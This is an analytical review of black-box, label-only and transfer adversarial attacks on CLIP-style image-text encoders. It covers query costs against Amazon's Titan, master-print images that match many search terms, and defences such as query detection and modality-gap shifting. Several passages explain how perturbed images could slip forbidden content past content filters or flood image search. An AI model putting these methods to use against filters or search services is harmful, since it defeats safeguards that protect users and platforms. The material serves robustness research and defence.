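
Zhang and colleagues used Square Attack to move an image's embedding towards a text of the attacker's choice. Write $c_k(x)$ for the cosine between image $x$ and text $k$, $t$ for the target text and $\mathcal{N}$ for a set of labels that are neither true of the image nor the target. The search then minimises

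$$L(x) = -c_t(x) + \log\sum_{k\in\mathcal{N}}\exp\big(c_k(x)\big)$$

The first term rewards similarity to the target and the second penalises similarity to the other labels. (The printed formula has a minus sign before the logarithm. This would reward similarity to the other labels, which is the opposite of what the paper describes, so it is presumably a misprint.)

The formula also lacks the scale $s$. Without it, a label with a cosine of 0.3 counts only 1.2 times as much in the second term as one with a cosine of 0.1, so the attacker is mostly trying to beat the average label. With a scale of 100, the closest label would count hundreds of millions of times as much, and the attacker would mostly be trying to beat that one. That would be closer to the real goal, but it might also bring back the problem of rivals that keep changing.

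For each ImageNet photo, Zhang and colleagues picked another image's label at random as the target. They allowed up to 100,000 queries and changes of up to 16/255 (about 0.063) per pixel value, and stopped once the photo's embedding was closer to the target label than to any other label. They used 100 photos for the open models and 50 for Amazon's Titan. In the table, "natural cosine" is the average cosine similarity between a photo and its own label.

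| Encoder | Start of the search | Success rate | Average queries | Cosine with target | Natural cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | Original photo | 98% | 18,942 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| AudioCLIP | Original photo | 100% | 4,112 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Titan | Original photo | 30% | 20,919 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Titan | Photo perturbed on surrogates | 42% | 18,019 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The attack needed less than a quarter as many queries against AudioCLIP as against ImageBind. AudioCLIP has a convolutional image encoder and ImageBind has a transformer, which fits the idea that square perturbations work well against convolutional networks, but the two models differ in many other ways.

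These perturbed photos are about as close to their targets as ordinary photos are to their own labels. That is enough to change a classification, but an attacker with gradients can get much closer. Under the same limit on changes, Zhang and colleagues' gradient attack on ImageBind reached an average cosine similarity of 0.96, and 0.57 even with changes of only 1/255. The query attack reached 0.37 when it used all 100,000 queries.

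Continuing the search after the first misclassification matters for systems that do more with an embedding than compare it with labels. Zhang and colleagues passed the ImageBind embeddings of the perturbed photos to an image generator. When the search had stopped at the first misclassification, none of the generated pictures had the target as their top label. After the full 100,000 queries, 38% did.

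### Surrogates and Amazon's Titan

The last row of the table shows the hybrid attack, in which Zhang and colleagues first perturbed the photos using open encoders and then continued with Square Attack.

Each surrogate alone worked very well against closely related models and hardly at all against others. Images made on a transformer version of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, fooled ImageBind 100% of the time and AudioCLIP 1%. Images made on OpenCLIP's ResNet-50 fooled AudioCLIP 88% of the time and ImageBind 0%. Images made on both surrogates at once fooled ImageBind 100% of the time and AudioCLIP 90%.

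Even the AudioCLIP figure comes from a partly trained version that was still similar to CLIP, and the images did not transfer to the fully trained model.

Only 3% of the surrogate-made images fooled Titan before any queries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Titan may be partly based on CLIP, or that the combined method also works on models unrelated to CLIP. A close relationship to CLIP seems unlikely, given how well the same method worked on models that descend from it.

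The surrogates may still have given the search a better starting point, but the evidence is thin. On 50 photos, the difference between 30% and 42% is six photos. (The 3% can't be a share of 50 photos, so it presumably comes from a larger sample.)

#### The price of an attack

Zhang and colleagues put the cost of the query-only attack at $125.51 per 100 images, at a time when Amazon charged $0.00006 per image query. That is about $1.26 per image, or roughly 20,900 queries, which matches the average in the table.

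This average can't include failed attacks that ran to the limit, because seven in ten attacks failed, and at 100,000 queries each they would have raised the average to at least 70,000. Either the average covers only the successes, or the researchers cut the failures short. If it covers only the successes, an attacker who also pays for the failures would spend about $15 per success with queries alone, and about $9 when starting from surrogates. Neither amount would deter someone with a commercial motive, although a service could still notice and block thousands of similar images.

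These results date from when ImageBind was new, and Amazon may have changed Titan since. More recent studies of embedding services have addressed other questions. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested eight embedding models, including commercial ones, but altered texts instead of images. In its tests of OpenCLIP, adding a few chosen tokens to a text made that text appear almost every time in searches for texts matching a picture. *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) studied privacy by measuring how much embeddings from Gemini, Cohere and others reveal about a picture's content. Neither paper shows whether a perturbed photo would fool the services people use in 2026.

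### Starting from a blank canvas

An attacker can start from a blank image instead of a photo. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) started from a white 224 × 224 image and searched for coloured dots that would make an encoder match the image to a chosen target.

Their method is even simpler than Square Attack. It picks one colour value of one pixel at random, replaces it with a random number between 0 and 1, and queries the encoder. It keeps the change if the cosine similarity with the target has risen and undoes it otherwise, which makes the search a form of hill climbing. The loss has no term for rival labels.

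Gupta and colleagues tried 50,000 such changes for each target. They worked only with open models, but that many queries would cost $3 at Titan's old price. On OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the targets were the 1,000 ImageNet class names in the form "a photo of a …". The finished image was closer to its target than to any of the other 999 prompts in 94.1% of cases, and the target was among the five closest prompts in 98.5%.

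The search kept changes to an average of 0.29% of the 150,528 colour values, or about 440, so it rejected more than 99% of the candidates. The resulting images are still white with a few hundred specks, but their average cosine similarity with the target was 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photos of the class and 0.18 for the blank canvas.

#### Random dots and other canvases

As a control, Gupta and colleagues made images with the same number of changed values, but with random positions and colours. With these images, the target ranked first 0.1% of the time, and its median rank was 504 out of 1,000.

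The ranks are less informative than they seem, because exactly one prompt comes first for any image. If someone makes images without regard to the target, the target will still come first about once in 1,000 times, whatever the encoder. The cosines are more informative. Random dots had an average cosine of 0.14 with the target, lower than the blank canvas, so dots in general don't increase an image's similarity to these prompts.

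The control also had only one try per target, while the hill climbing had 50,000. A fairer test, like Botocan and colleagues' random search, would draw 50,000 random sets of dots for each target and keep the best.

The success rate depends heavily on the starting canvas. It fell to 35.3% with a black canvas and to 0.1% with a canvas of random noise. Gupta and colleagues think a few changes can have a large effect on a plain background but disappear in a noisy one. On noise, the search accepted only about 45 changes per image, a tenth as many as on white.

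#### Other encoders

The next table shows how the images performed on the encoder used to make them and on other encoders. DINOv3 was trained only on images and has no text encoder, so its target for each ImageNet class was the average embedding of photos from that class.

| Images made on | Tested on | Target first | Target in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | Same encoder | 94.1% | 98.5% |
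| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | Same encoder | 91.3% | 97.4% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | DINOv3 ViT-B/16 | 0.6% | 2.1% |

Patch size made little difference to the attack, but several hundred dots can reach nearly every patch in both encoders, whereas 16 pixels can't. More patches may therefore still make an encoder more robust, which could explain AltCLIP's results in the previous section.

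The images barely transfer, even between two versions of the same model. When Gupta and colleagues ran the search on DINOv3 itself, however, the chosen class came first 85.8% of the time. Each encoder apparently matches different meaningless patterns to a given class, so an attacker has to query the target encoder or have a copy of it.

The images also often fail after simple edits. In a test with 64 of the ImageNet targets on ViT-B/16, ordinary JPEG compression cut the success rate from 93.8% to 14.1%, and cropping away the outer 10% cut it to 4.7%. Gupta and colleagues compressed and cropped their images only after the search had finished. An attacker who runs the search through a service's real upload system might do better, because the scores would already include the effect of any compression or cropping.

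### One image that matches many texts

*Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, by Matthias Freiberger and colleagues, describes pictures that match many texts at once. The name comes from "master prints", artificial fingerprints that match many people's fingers. For a set of texts $T$, the search looks for the image $x$ that maximises

$$\min_{k\in T} c_k(x)$$

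The score is the lowest of the image's cosine similarities with those texts. Using the minimum prevents the search from ending with an image that matches a few of the texts very well but matches the others poorly.

The black-box version uses Stable Diffusion's autoencoder as its image generator, which can turn a list of 3,136 numbers into a 224 × 224 picture. CMA-ES, the evolutionary method from the previous section, searches by proposing lists of numbers, and CLIP's scores show which of the resulting pictures are best.

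The search attacked CLIP ViT-L/14 on 25 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. It ran for 50,000 rounds with about 28 candidates each, which comes to about 1.4 million queries, or 56,000 per class. This is close to SPOOK's 50,000 per target. The same pictures would probably fool AltCLIP, which has the same image encoder and a text encoder that imitates CLIP's, but the study did not test it.

Freiberger and colleagues compared the finished picture with real photos of the 25 classes by their cosine similarity to each class name. The picture outscored 97.9% of the photos, and two versions that used gradients outscored more than 99.7%.

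CLIPMasterPrints takes one text and ranks images, as a search engine does, whereas SPOOK's success rate comes from taking one image and ranking 1,000 texts, as a classifier does. An image can do very well on one measure and badly on the other because of how contrastive models arrange their embeddings.

### The gap between images and texts

In CLIP, even a well-matched photo and text usually have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. One reason is that image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space, a separation called the modality gap. Training permits this gap for the reason given in section 1. Freiberger and colleagues credit the first account of the gap to Liang and colleagues, who in 2022 traced it to the transformer architecture and the contrastive loss.

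To see how an attacker can use the gap, write $u$ for an image's embedding, scaled to length 1, and split the embedding of text $k$ into the average of all text embeddings, $\bar{v}$, and the remainder, $r_k$. The cosine then has two parts:

$$u\cdot v_k = u\cdot\bar{v} + u\cdot r_k$$

The first part is the same for every text and measures how far the image leans towards the region where texts lie. The gap keeps this part low for ordinary photos. The second part measures how well the image fits the particular text.

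As an invented example, suppose a dog photo scores 0.30 with the text "dog", with 0.15 from each part. An artificial picture might get 0.31 from the first part and only 0.02 from the second with every text. It would then score 0.33 for every text and beat the dog photo in a search for "dog". A classifier would have low confidence in any label for the picture, because the first part cancels out when we compare texts for the same image.

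The loss that Zhang and colleagues used subtracts roughly the average cosine with the other labels. By the same formula, this removes most of the shared part, so the search has to find changes that favour the target. SPOOK's hill climbing has no such correction and could have raised only the shared part, but its high success rate at ranking texts means that it raised the specific part too.

#### Does the gap cause the weakness?

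Freiberger and colleagues' black-box picture had an average cosine of about 0.27 with the 975 ImageNet classes that the search had not targeted, and it scored higher than 74% of those classes' own photos. They suggest this is because many of these classes are related to the 25 targets. In a separate test, pictures made with gradients to match half the terms for kinds of dog, for example, matched the other half almost as well.

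Related meanings probably contribute, but 25 random classes are unlikely to have close relatives among most of the other 975, which include very different animals, tools and vehicles. A picture with a high shared part would match all of them to some extent, whether or not they were related to the 25.

The best evidence that the gap matters comes from narrowing it. Freiberger and colleagues took the difference between the average image and text embeddings, then moved every image embedding towards the texts and every text embedding towards the images, each by a quarter of that difference. They chose this amount to keep the model's accuracy close to its original level. The black-box picture then outscored only 1.3% of the real photos, down from 97.9%.

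That figure overstates how well the defence works, because the picture came from a search on the unshifted model. A new search on the shifted model produced a picture that beat 38.6% of the photos, and a new gradient attack reached 63.2%. So the gap probably accounts for a good part of the weakness, but clearly not all of it.

The weakness also extends beyond CLIP's transformers. Freiberger and colleagues used gradients to make such pictures for BLIP and SigLIP, two later models, and the pictures scored clearly higher than real photos. On a convolutional CLIP, they only matched the scores of real photos.

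### Which systems are at risk

Perturbed photos are the biggest threat to classifiers and content filters. To get a forbidden picture past a filter, an attacker needs an image in which people still see the forbidden content but whose embedding lies close to that of a harmless text. Zhang and colleagues' method can produce such images.

A white canvas with dots could cause false alarms, but it can't be used to smuggle content because it contains none. It could also get into a collection that accepts images if they are similar enough to their captions. Companies and researchers use CLIP-style scores this way to clean up data, and an attacker could fill such a collection with worthless images.

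Master prints mainly threaten image search. Freiberger and colleagues describe three uses: pushing pictures of a censored topic out of the top results, showing one product to people who search for many different brands, and filling the results with nonsense. With ordinary perturbed images, an attacker would need a separate image for each search term.

The seller in section 1, who wanted his photo to appear under unrelated searches, could not query the search engine's index. He doesn't need to if the search engine uses an embedding service that anyone can pay for. He can embed his photo and any search term with the same service, compute their cosine similarity himself and upload the photo once the attack's search has finished. He still won't know how high it will rank, since that depends on the other photos in the index.

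#### Would anyone notice?

Gupta and colleagues accept that nobody would mistake a white canvas with dots for a spaniel. They say they wanted to study how encoders represent images, not to produce realistic attacks.

Freiberger and colleagues answer that often no one looks at the pictures first, because search engines collect images from the web automatically and many sites accept uploads through a form. This is a good answer if the attacker only wants to bury other pictures or spoil the results, since the damage happens even if every user can see that something is wrong. It is weaker for advertising, where the picture has to appeal to the person who sees it. Their more natural-looking pictures could work there, but making them requires the model's weights.

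Software can also look for such pictures. Freiberger and colleagues trained a network that recognised their natural-looking pictures with 99% accuracy. In *FoCLIP*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) made similar pictures with gradients. They found that removing the colour made the pictures' scores fall sharply, and used this drop to detect them with 91% accuracy. Neither result covers the black-box pictures or attacks that try to avoid detection.

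A second encoder might be enough to catch SPOOK's images, since they almost never fool an encoder they weren't made for. A system could reject any image on which two encoders disagree strongly. This would work less well against perturbed photos, since Zhang and colleagues fooled two quite different encoders with the same image by using models related to both to make it.

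## Attacking with only the predicted label

The searches in the previous section all rely on a number that changes slightly with each small step of progress. A service that returns only a label does not provide that number.

An attacker who sees only the predicted label can still get a numerical signal by measuring how much an image must change before its label does. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts with a large change that already fools the model, then shrinks it while keeping the label wrong. Later attacks need far fewer queries. In 2026, one such attack changed a large contrastive model's label on all 200 test images, using only about 100 queries each for half of them.

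### Finding the boundary

The decision boundary consists of the points where the model's top label changes. Take a direction $d$ that contains a +1 or a −1 for every colour value in the image. The distance from image $x$ to the boundary along $d$ is

$$g(d) = \min\{\,r > 0 : \hat{y}(x + r\,d) \neq y\,\}$$

Moving a distance $r$ in this direction raises or lowers every value by $r$, except for values that stop at 0 or 1. So $g(d)$ is also the L-infinity size of the smallest change along $d$ that fools the model. With a budget of 0.05, the attacker needs a direction for which $g(d)$ is at most 0.05.

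A binary search finds this distance by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. The table uses an invented direction along which the predicted label for the dog photo from section 1 changes to "wolf" at a distance of 0.23.

| Query | Distance tried | Label | The boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Wolf | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | Wolf | 0 and 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | Dog | 0.125 and 0.25 |
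| 4 | 0.1875 | Dog | 0.1875 and 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.2188 | Dog | 0.2188 and 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.2344 | Wolf | 0.2188 and 0.2344 |

Four more queries narrow the interval to about 0.001. The attacker now has a number to minimise, but finding it took ten queries, and comparing two directions this way takes about 20. A service that returns scores, by contrast, gives a measure of progress with every query.

The search also relies on the label staying wrong beyond the boundary. If the label changes from "dog" to "wolf" and back again, the search will still end at a point where the label changes, but there may be a nearer one.

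### Estimating the direction of the boundary

Tiny changes to an image almost never change its label when the image is far from the boundary, but about half of them do when it is on the boundary. The changes that do so tend to point away from the correct label. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses this to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it, which an attacker with the model's weights could compute as a gradient.

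Their attack, HopSkipJump, works like this:

1. Mix random noise into the photo until the model mislabels it, then use a binary search to move back towards the original photo, stopping just before the label becomes correct.
2. Try $B$ tiny random changes from that point, query the model with each, and estimate the normal from the labels.
3. Take a step in the estimated direction, halving the step until the image at the end of it has a wrong label.
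4. Use another binary search to move back towards the original photo, and repeat from step 2.

In its basic form, the estimate in step 2 is

$$\hat{n} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi_b\,u_b$$

where $u_b$ is a random direction and $\phi_b$ is +1 if the small change along $u_b$ gives a wrong label and −1 if the label is correct. The batch size $B$ starts at 100 and grows as the attack goes on.

The estimate is rough because an image has so many colour values. If the boundary is nearly flat around the starting point, 100 random changes to a 224 × 224 image give a direction whose cosine with the true normal is only about 0.02. That is still ten times the typical cosine for one random direction.

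Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on a ResNet-50 and 100 ImageNet images that the network had labelled correctly. The median L-infinity size of the change to the image was 0.057 after 1,000 queries, 0.017 after 5,000 and 0.007 after 20,000. The Boundary Attack needed larger changes, with medians of 0.262, 0.234 and 0.030 after the same numbers of queries. One reason is that the Boundary Attack discards every trial step that brings back the correct label, whereas HopSkipJump also uses the information from those steps.

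A targeted attack, which aims for a particular wrong label, was much harder. The search has to start from an image that already has the target label. After 20,000 queries, the median change was 0.091, 13 times as large as in the untargeted attack.

### Searching over signs

Another family of attacks works without estimating the normal. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) searches directly for a pattern of plus and minus signs with a short distance to the boundary. Like Square Attack, it moves every value up or down by the full amount.

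A 224 × 224 image has $2^{150{,}528}$ possible sign patterns, so RayS starts with large groups of values. The first pattern is all plus signs, which brightens the whole image. RayS then divides the list of colour values into two equal parts and flips the signs in each part in turn, keeping a flip if it shortens the distance to the boundary. It repeats this with four parts, then eight, and so on.

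Measuring those distances by binary search takes many queries. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) uses fewer because the attacker only needs to know which of two patterns changes the label at a shorter distance. Suppose the best distance so far is 0.23 and two new patterns reach the boundary at 0.21 and 0.17. Both change the label at 0.23, but only the second does at 0.19, so the attack keeps the second pattern and takes 0.19 as its new best distance. This comparison takes four queries instead of 20 because the attack doesn't have to find the exact boundary distances.

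Sign patterns suit an L-infinity budget because they can change every pixel value by the maximum allowed. Under an L2 budget, it can be better to concentrate the change on the values that matter most, which methods that estimate the normal to the decision boundary can do.

### What DPAttack adds

DPAttack (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*) compares patterns the same way ADBA does, but it starts the search from a different place and groups the colour values differently.

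#### A better starting direction

DPAttack divides the image into small square blocks and breaks each block down into frequencies, as JPEG compression does. Low frequencies describe gradual changes in brightness or colour, and high frequencies describe fine detail. The attack measures how much each frequency varies from block to block in the original photo, then adds random noise to each frequency in proportion to that variation. It converts the result back into pixels and keeps only the sign of each change, all without querying the model.

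The idea is that models are most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in natural images. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding noise to 1,000 ImageNet images, one frequency at a time. For a ViT-B/32 classifier, the correlation between sensitivity and natural variation was 0.81 for brightness and about 0.9 for the two colour channels. For a ResNet-50, it was above 0.9 for colour but only 0.03 for brightness, the channel the models were most sensitive to.

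Yet the starting direction worked very well on the ResNet-50, where its average distance to the boundary was 0.078, compared with 0.354 for ADBA's and 0.518 for RayS's. Two simpler patterns did nearly as well, with random coloured squares at 0.091 and alternating groups of plus and minus signs at 0.108. So most of the improvement on this network probably comes from the coarse pattern of mixed signs, and only a little from the frequencies.

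The full attack also tries the coloured squares, after removing fine detail, and starts from whichever of the two patterns is closer to the boundary. A "dynamic" variant chooses the block size separately for each image, which takes about 15 queries on ordinary models. The other variant uses the fixed block size that Liu and colleagues found had the highest average success rate across the query budgets. Because that choice relied on the attack's results, the dynamic variant is a fairer guide to what an attacker could achieve.

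#### Keeping runs together

The starting pattern contains runs of neighbouring values with the same sign. RayS and ADBA divide the image into equal parts, which would split these runs. DPAttack instead flips each run as a whole.

Suppose eight neighbouring values have the signs + + + − − − − +, and the best pattern would be all plus signs. Flipping the run of four minus signs corrects everything in one step. If we divide the eight values into equal halves, the first half has three correct signs and one wrong one, so flipping it would make the pattern worse. Flipping the second half corrects three signs but spoils one. The search would then have to keep dividing down to single values to fix the two remaining errors.

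For a 224 × 224 image, there are roughly 6,000 to 20,000 runs, depending on the block size, instead of 150,528 separate values.

Liu and colleagues prove that this search beats equal division on average, but the proof assumes that the signs of the true gradient also come in blocks and that the starting pattern partly matches them. Their measurements cast doubt on the first assumption. Where the gradient is largest, its sign changes about every value in convolutional networks and about every two values in vision transformers. The runs that the search flips are at least seven values long on average, so flipping a whole run can't get all of those signs right. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the proof is.

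One such experiment separated the two changes, using a ViT-B/32 classifier and 500 queries per image.

| Starting direction | Equal parts | Whole runs |
|---|---|---|
| All plus signs | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| DPAttack's start | 77.0% | 85.5% |

The new grouping can't help when all the signs are the same, because they form a single run. At this budget, the new start gave little advantage without the new grouping. With 100 queries or fewer, however, going back to equal parts lowered DPAttack's success rate by at most 2.5 percentage points, so its early successes came almost entirely from the new start.

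### Results on a contrastive model

Liu and colleagues also attacked CLIPA ViT-H/14, a CLIP-type model that takes 336 × 336 images and divides them into 576 patches. They tested it on ObjectNet, photos of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, where it labels 77.4% of images correctly without an attack. The attacker saw only which category had the highest cosine similarity and could change each pixel value by at most 0.05. The table gives untargeted success rates on 200 images.

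| Queries allowed | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack, fixed | DPAttack, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 21.5% | 0% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 37.0% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 20.5% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 44.5% | 50.0% |
| 500 | 23.5% | 38.0% | 49.5% | 65.5% | 67.5% |
| 1,000 | 25.0% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 77.0% | 78.5% |
| 3,000 | 26.5% | 73.0% | 82.5% | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| 40,000 | 40.0% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100% |

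Liu and colleagues count any wrong label as a success, so the zeros in the first row mean that the model must have labelled all 200 images correctly before the attack. It would have mislabelled about 23% of a random sample of ObjectNet, and every method's success rate would have started at about that level.

DPAttack's advantage is largest with few queries. With 50 queries, its dynamic variant succeeded more than five times as often as ADBA, but with 40,000, their success counts differed by only one image. The dynamic variant's median was 103 queries, but some images were so much harder than others that its average was 1,555.

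Small differences in the table mean little because the test used only 200 images. The gap between the two DPAttack variants at 1,000 queries, for example, is three images. RayS did slightly better with 30,000 queries (96.5%) than with 40,000. Each budget was presumably a separate run, since continuing the same attacks with more queries could not have made the result worse.

DPAttack succeeded against CLIPA even though CLIPA's image encoder is deeper than AltCLIP's and uses more patches. Depth and patch count might explain why AltCLIP resisted pixel attacks relatively well. They may still slow an attack down, but testing this fairly would require running DPAttack on smaller encoders with the same images.

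This evidence also covers only one model on one dataset, so we can't infer from it how ALIGN, AltCLIP or GroupViT would compare. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) describes another label-only attack, but it targets BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, which generate text about an image instead of matching it to a list of labels.

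### How a weak attack makes a model look robust

We can estimate CLIPA's robust accuracy from its clean accuracy and the attacks' success rates. With 1,000 queries per image, it is about 58% under HopSkipJump, 30% under ADBA and 17% under the dynamic DPAttack. The model, the images and the limit on how much each image can change are the same in all three cases. Someone who tested only with HopSkipJump might conclude that CLIPA is fairly robust.

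A small query budget can be just as misleading. ADBA lowers accuracy only from 77.4% to about 72% with 50 queries, but to less than 1% with 40,000.

HopSkipJump's poor results on CLIPA may be due more to its settings than to the method. In Liu and colleagues' test on a ResNet-50, the attack succeeded within the 0.05 limit on only 21% of images after 5,000 queries. But in Chen and colleagues' test, also on a ResNet-50, the median change after 5,000 queries was 0.017, so at least half of their attacks would have succeeded within that limit.

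Liu and colleagues changed HopSkipJump's batch size because the default of 100 can't succeed with fewer than 100 queries. A smaller batch lets the attack start moving sooner but gives a noisier estimate of the normal, which could limit its later progress. On CLIPA, the attack's success rate rose by only six points between 100 and 3,000 queries, which suggests it got stuck. The two studies also used different images and perhaps different weights, so the batch size may not explain the whole difference.

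Even an attack with full access to the weights can overstate a model's robustness. Chen and Gu ran RayS on several defences whose designers claimed the best robust accuracy at the time. RayS lowered accuracy by as much as 28% more than PGD, a standard attack that follows the gradient. Hiding the gradient doesn't stop RayS or Square Attack.

### Hiding scores and limiting queries

Hiding the scores protects a model less than the figures in section 1 suggest, at least against untargeted attacks. Those figures came from an older attack that aimed for chosen labels. With a limit of 0.05, DPAttack fooled a ResNet-50 on every image, using an average of 180 queries. Square Attack averaged 73, but on different images, so the ratio is only approximate.

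An untargeted attack is enough against a content filter with two labels, "allowed" and "forbidden", because the only wrong label for a forbidden picture is "allowed". The seller who wants his photo to appear under a particular search term needs a targeted attack. DPAttack is less suited to this because, according to Liu and colleagues, its starting direction may do little to guide an image towards a chosen class.

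A service can also limit how often each customer may query it. Chen and colleagues point out that such limits make slow attacks impractical, and that a service could treat many similar images sent in a short time as fraud. The limits would have to be strict, because when they wrote, Google's image service accepted 1,800 requests a minute, enough for 40,000 queries in about 22 minutes.

With a limit of 50 queries per image, DPAttack would still have succeeded on about 40% of the CLIPA images. Liu and colleagues also tested it on four commercial labelling services whose models are not public. The dynamic variant, with changes of up to 0.05, succeeded on 75% to 100% of the images, using about 20 queries on average.

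Detecting similar images is a more promising defence than counting queries, because an attack normally sends many slightly different versions of one picture. It could stop ordinary forms of these attacks without hindering customers who send thousands of unrelated photos, though an attacker who knows about the detector can try to evade it.

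## Perturbations prepared on another model

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the whole perturbation on a surrogate model and sends the target only the finished image. A service that checks for runs of similar images won't detect the attack, because it receives only one.

Images perturbed using another model fool the target less reliably than images made by querying the target itself. When researchers first tested small image changes across vision-language models in 2023, most of the changes failed on models other than the one they were made on. Attacks from 2025 succeed on up to three quarters of images when both models are CLIP encoders, but they also change a word in each caption, which accounts for part of their success.

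### Why a perturbation can carry over

Suppose an attacker wants a photo to stop matching its caption. Write $c_S$ for the cosine between the two on the surrogate and $c_T$ for the same cosine on the target. With a limit of $\epsilon$ on the change to each colour value, the quickest way to lower $c_S$ is to move every value by $\epsilon$ against the surrogate's gradient. If the change is small enough for gradients to predict its effect, the target's cosine changes by about

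$$\Delta c_T \approx -\epsilon\,(2a-1)\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial c_T}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Here $a$ is the share of colour values on which the two gradients have the same sign, weighted by how much each value matters to the target. If the surrogate is the target, $a$ is 1 and the attack has its full effect. If the two gradients are unrelated, $a$ is about 0.5 and the helpful and harmful changes cancel out. When $a$ is 0.55, the attack has a tenth of its full effect.

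An attacker with the target's weights can often move a cosine by several tenths. A perturbation prepared on another model may succeed with a tenth of that effect, since the label in the dog example from section 1 changed once two cosines had each moved by 0.016.

The gradients are similar where both encoders rely on the same image features, which is more likely if they share training data or an architecture, and differ where each network has its own quirks. An attack that runs for many steps also exploits the surrogate's quirks, so it can succeed almost every time on the surrogate but rarely on other models. In one test in *MAA* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2025), image changes that an older attack computed on CLIP ViT-B/16 fooled that model 99.9% of the time but fooled CLIP ViT-L/14 only 8.3% of the time.

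### Making the perturbation less specific

Attackers have three usual ways to avoid fitting the surrogate too closely. They can use several surrogates, resize or crop the image at random during the attack, or try to change the image's features instead of its label. With $M$ surrogates, the first two lead to an objective of this form:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\Big[\cos\big(f_m(r(x+\delta)),\,g_m(t)\big)\Big]$$

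Here $f_m$ and $g_m$ are the image and text encoders of surrogate $m$, $w_m$ is its weight, $r$ is a random resizing or crop, and $t$ is the matching caption. To pull the image towards a chosen text instead, the attacker replaces $t$ with that text and maximises the sum.

In the third method, the attacker replaces $g_m(t)$ with $f_m(x)$, the embedding of the original photo, and may also compare the original and perturbed photos at the network's inner layers. This requires no caption or label, and the resulting perturbation may disrupt any system built on a similar encoder.

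Minimising the sum of cosines over several surrogates can favour a perturbation that hardly affects one of them. Suppose a photo and its caption have a cosine of 0.30 on each of two surrogates. One perturbation lowers these cosines to −0.10 and 0.28, and another lowers both to 0.12. The first perturbation gives the smaller sum (0.18 against 0.24), although it hardly affects the second surrogate. Minimising the larger of the two cosines would select the second perturbation, which seems more likely to work on a third model.

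The choice of surrogates matters as much as their number. A near-copy of a model already in the set adds little, and a model unlike the target may add nothing. In the *Adversarial Illusions* experiments in section 3, for example, images made on a transformer and a convolutional network together fooled relatives of both. Zhang, Bai and Huang point out that a suitable set can be hard to assemble, though this is less of a problem when attacking a CLIP-type model, because so many are public. The main retrieval experiments below used one surrogate at a time, so their success rates may understate what a well-prepared attacker could achieve.

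### Changing the photo and the caption

Most transfer studies of these models test image-text retrieval, in which the model ranks a collection of captions for a given photo, or photos for a given caption. An attack on a photo succeeds if none of the photo's correct captions ranks first.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe *Set-level Guidance Attack* as the first study of how attacks transfer between such models. They used two CLIP models (ViT-B/16 and ResNet-101), ALBEF and TCL. ALBEF and TCL have the same architecture but different training objectives. Like CLIP, they compare embeddings, but they then pass the best candidates to another network that processes image and text together.

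Lu and colleagues noticed that a perturbed photo could move away from one of its captions and towards another. Of the images that an older attack had made to fool ALBEF, 42% to 47% failed on the other models for this kind of reason. Their own attack, SGA, therefore uses all the captions at once:

1. Collect about five captions for the photo, and copies of the photo at 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5 times its size.
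2. Replace one word in each caption, choosing the replacement that gives the lowest cosine with the original photo. A language model, BERT, proposes the candidates.
3. Perturb the photo to lower its cosines with all the altered captions, at all five sizes.
4. Return to the original caption and replace one word again, this time to lower its cosine with the perturbed photo.

Step 3 runs the gradient attack PGD for ten iterations and changes no colour value by more than 2/255. The table gives image-to-text success rates on Flickr30K, a collection of photos with five captions each. "Image only" is plain PGD, and "text only" replaces one word and leaves the photo unchanged.

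| Made on | Tested on | Image only | Text only | SGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Same model | 70.9% | 28.3% | 99.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ResNet-101 | 5.4% | 30.4% | 38.8% |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 1.1% | 27.1% | 31.2% |
| ALBEF | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 9.0% | 29.3% | 33.4% |
| ALBEF | TCL | 3.1% | 12.6% | 45.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | ALBEF | 2.5% | 9.6% | 13.4% |

SGA clearly transfers between ALBEF and TCL. But when the target is a CLIP model, most of its success comes from the replaced words, and the perturbed photo adds only four to eight points.

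The replacement words may not really be adversarial either. They fooled CLIP ViT-B/16 between 27% and 30% of the time whichever model was used to choose them, and words chosen using CLIP ViT-B/16 itself did no better than those chosen using ALBEF. If the attack exploited weaknesses particular to a model, words chosen using the target should have done best. More likely, replacing an important word makes the caption a worse description of the photo. Replacing the same words with random ones would have been a useful control.

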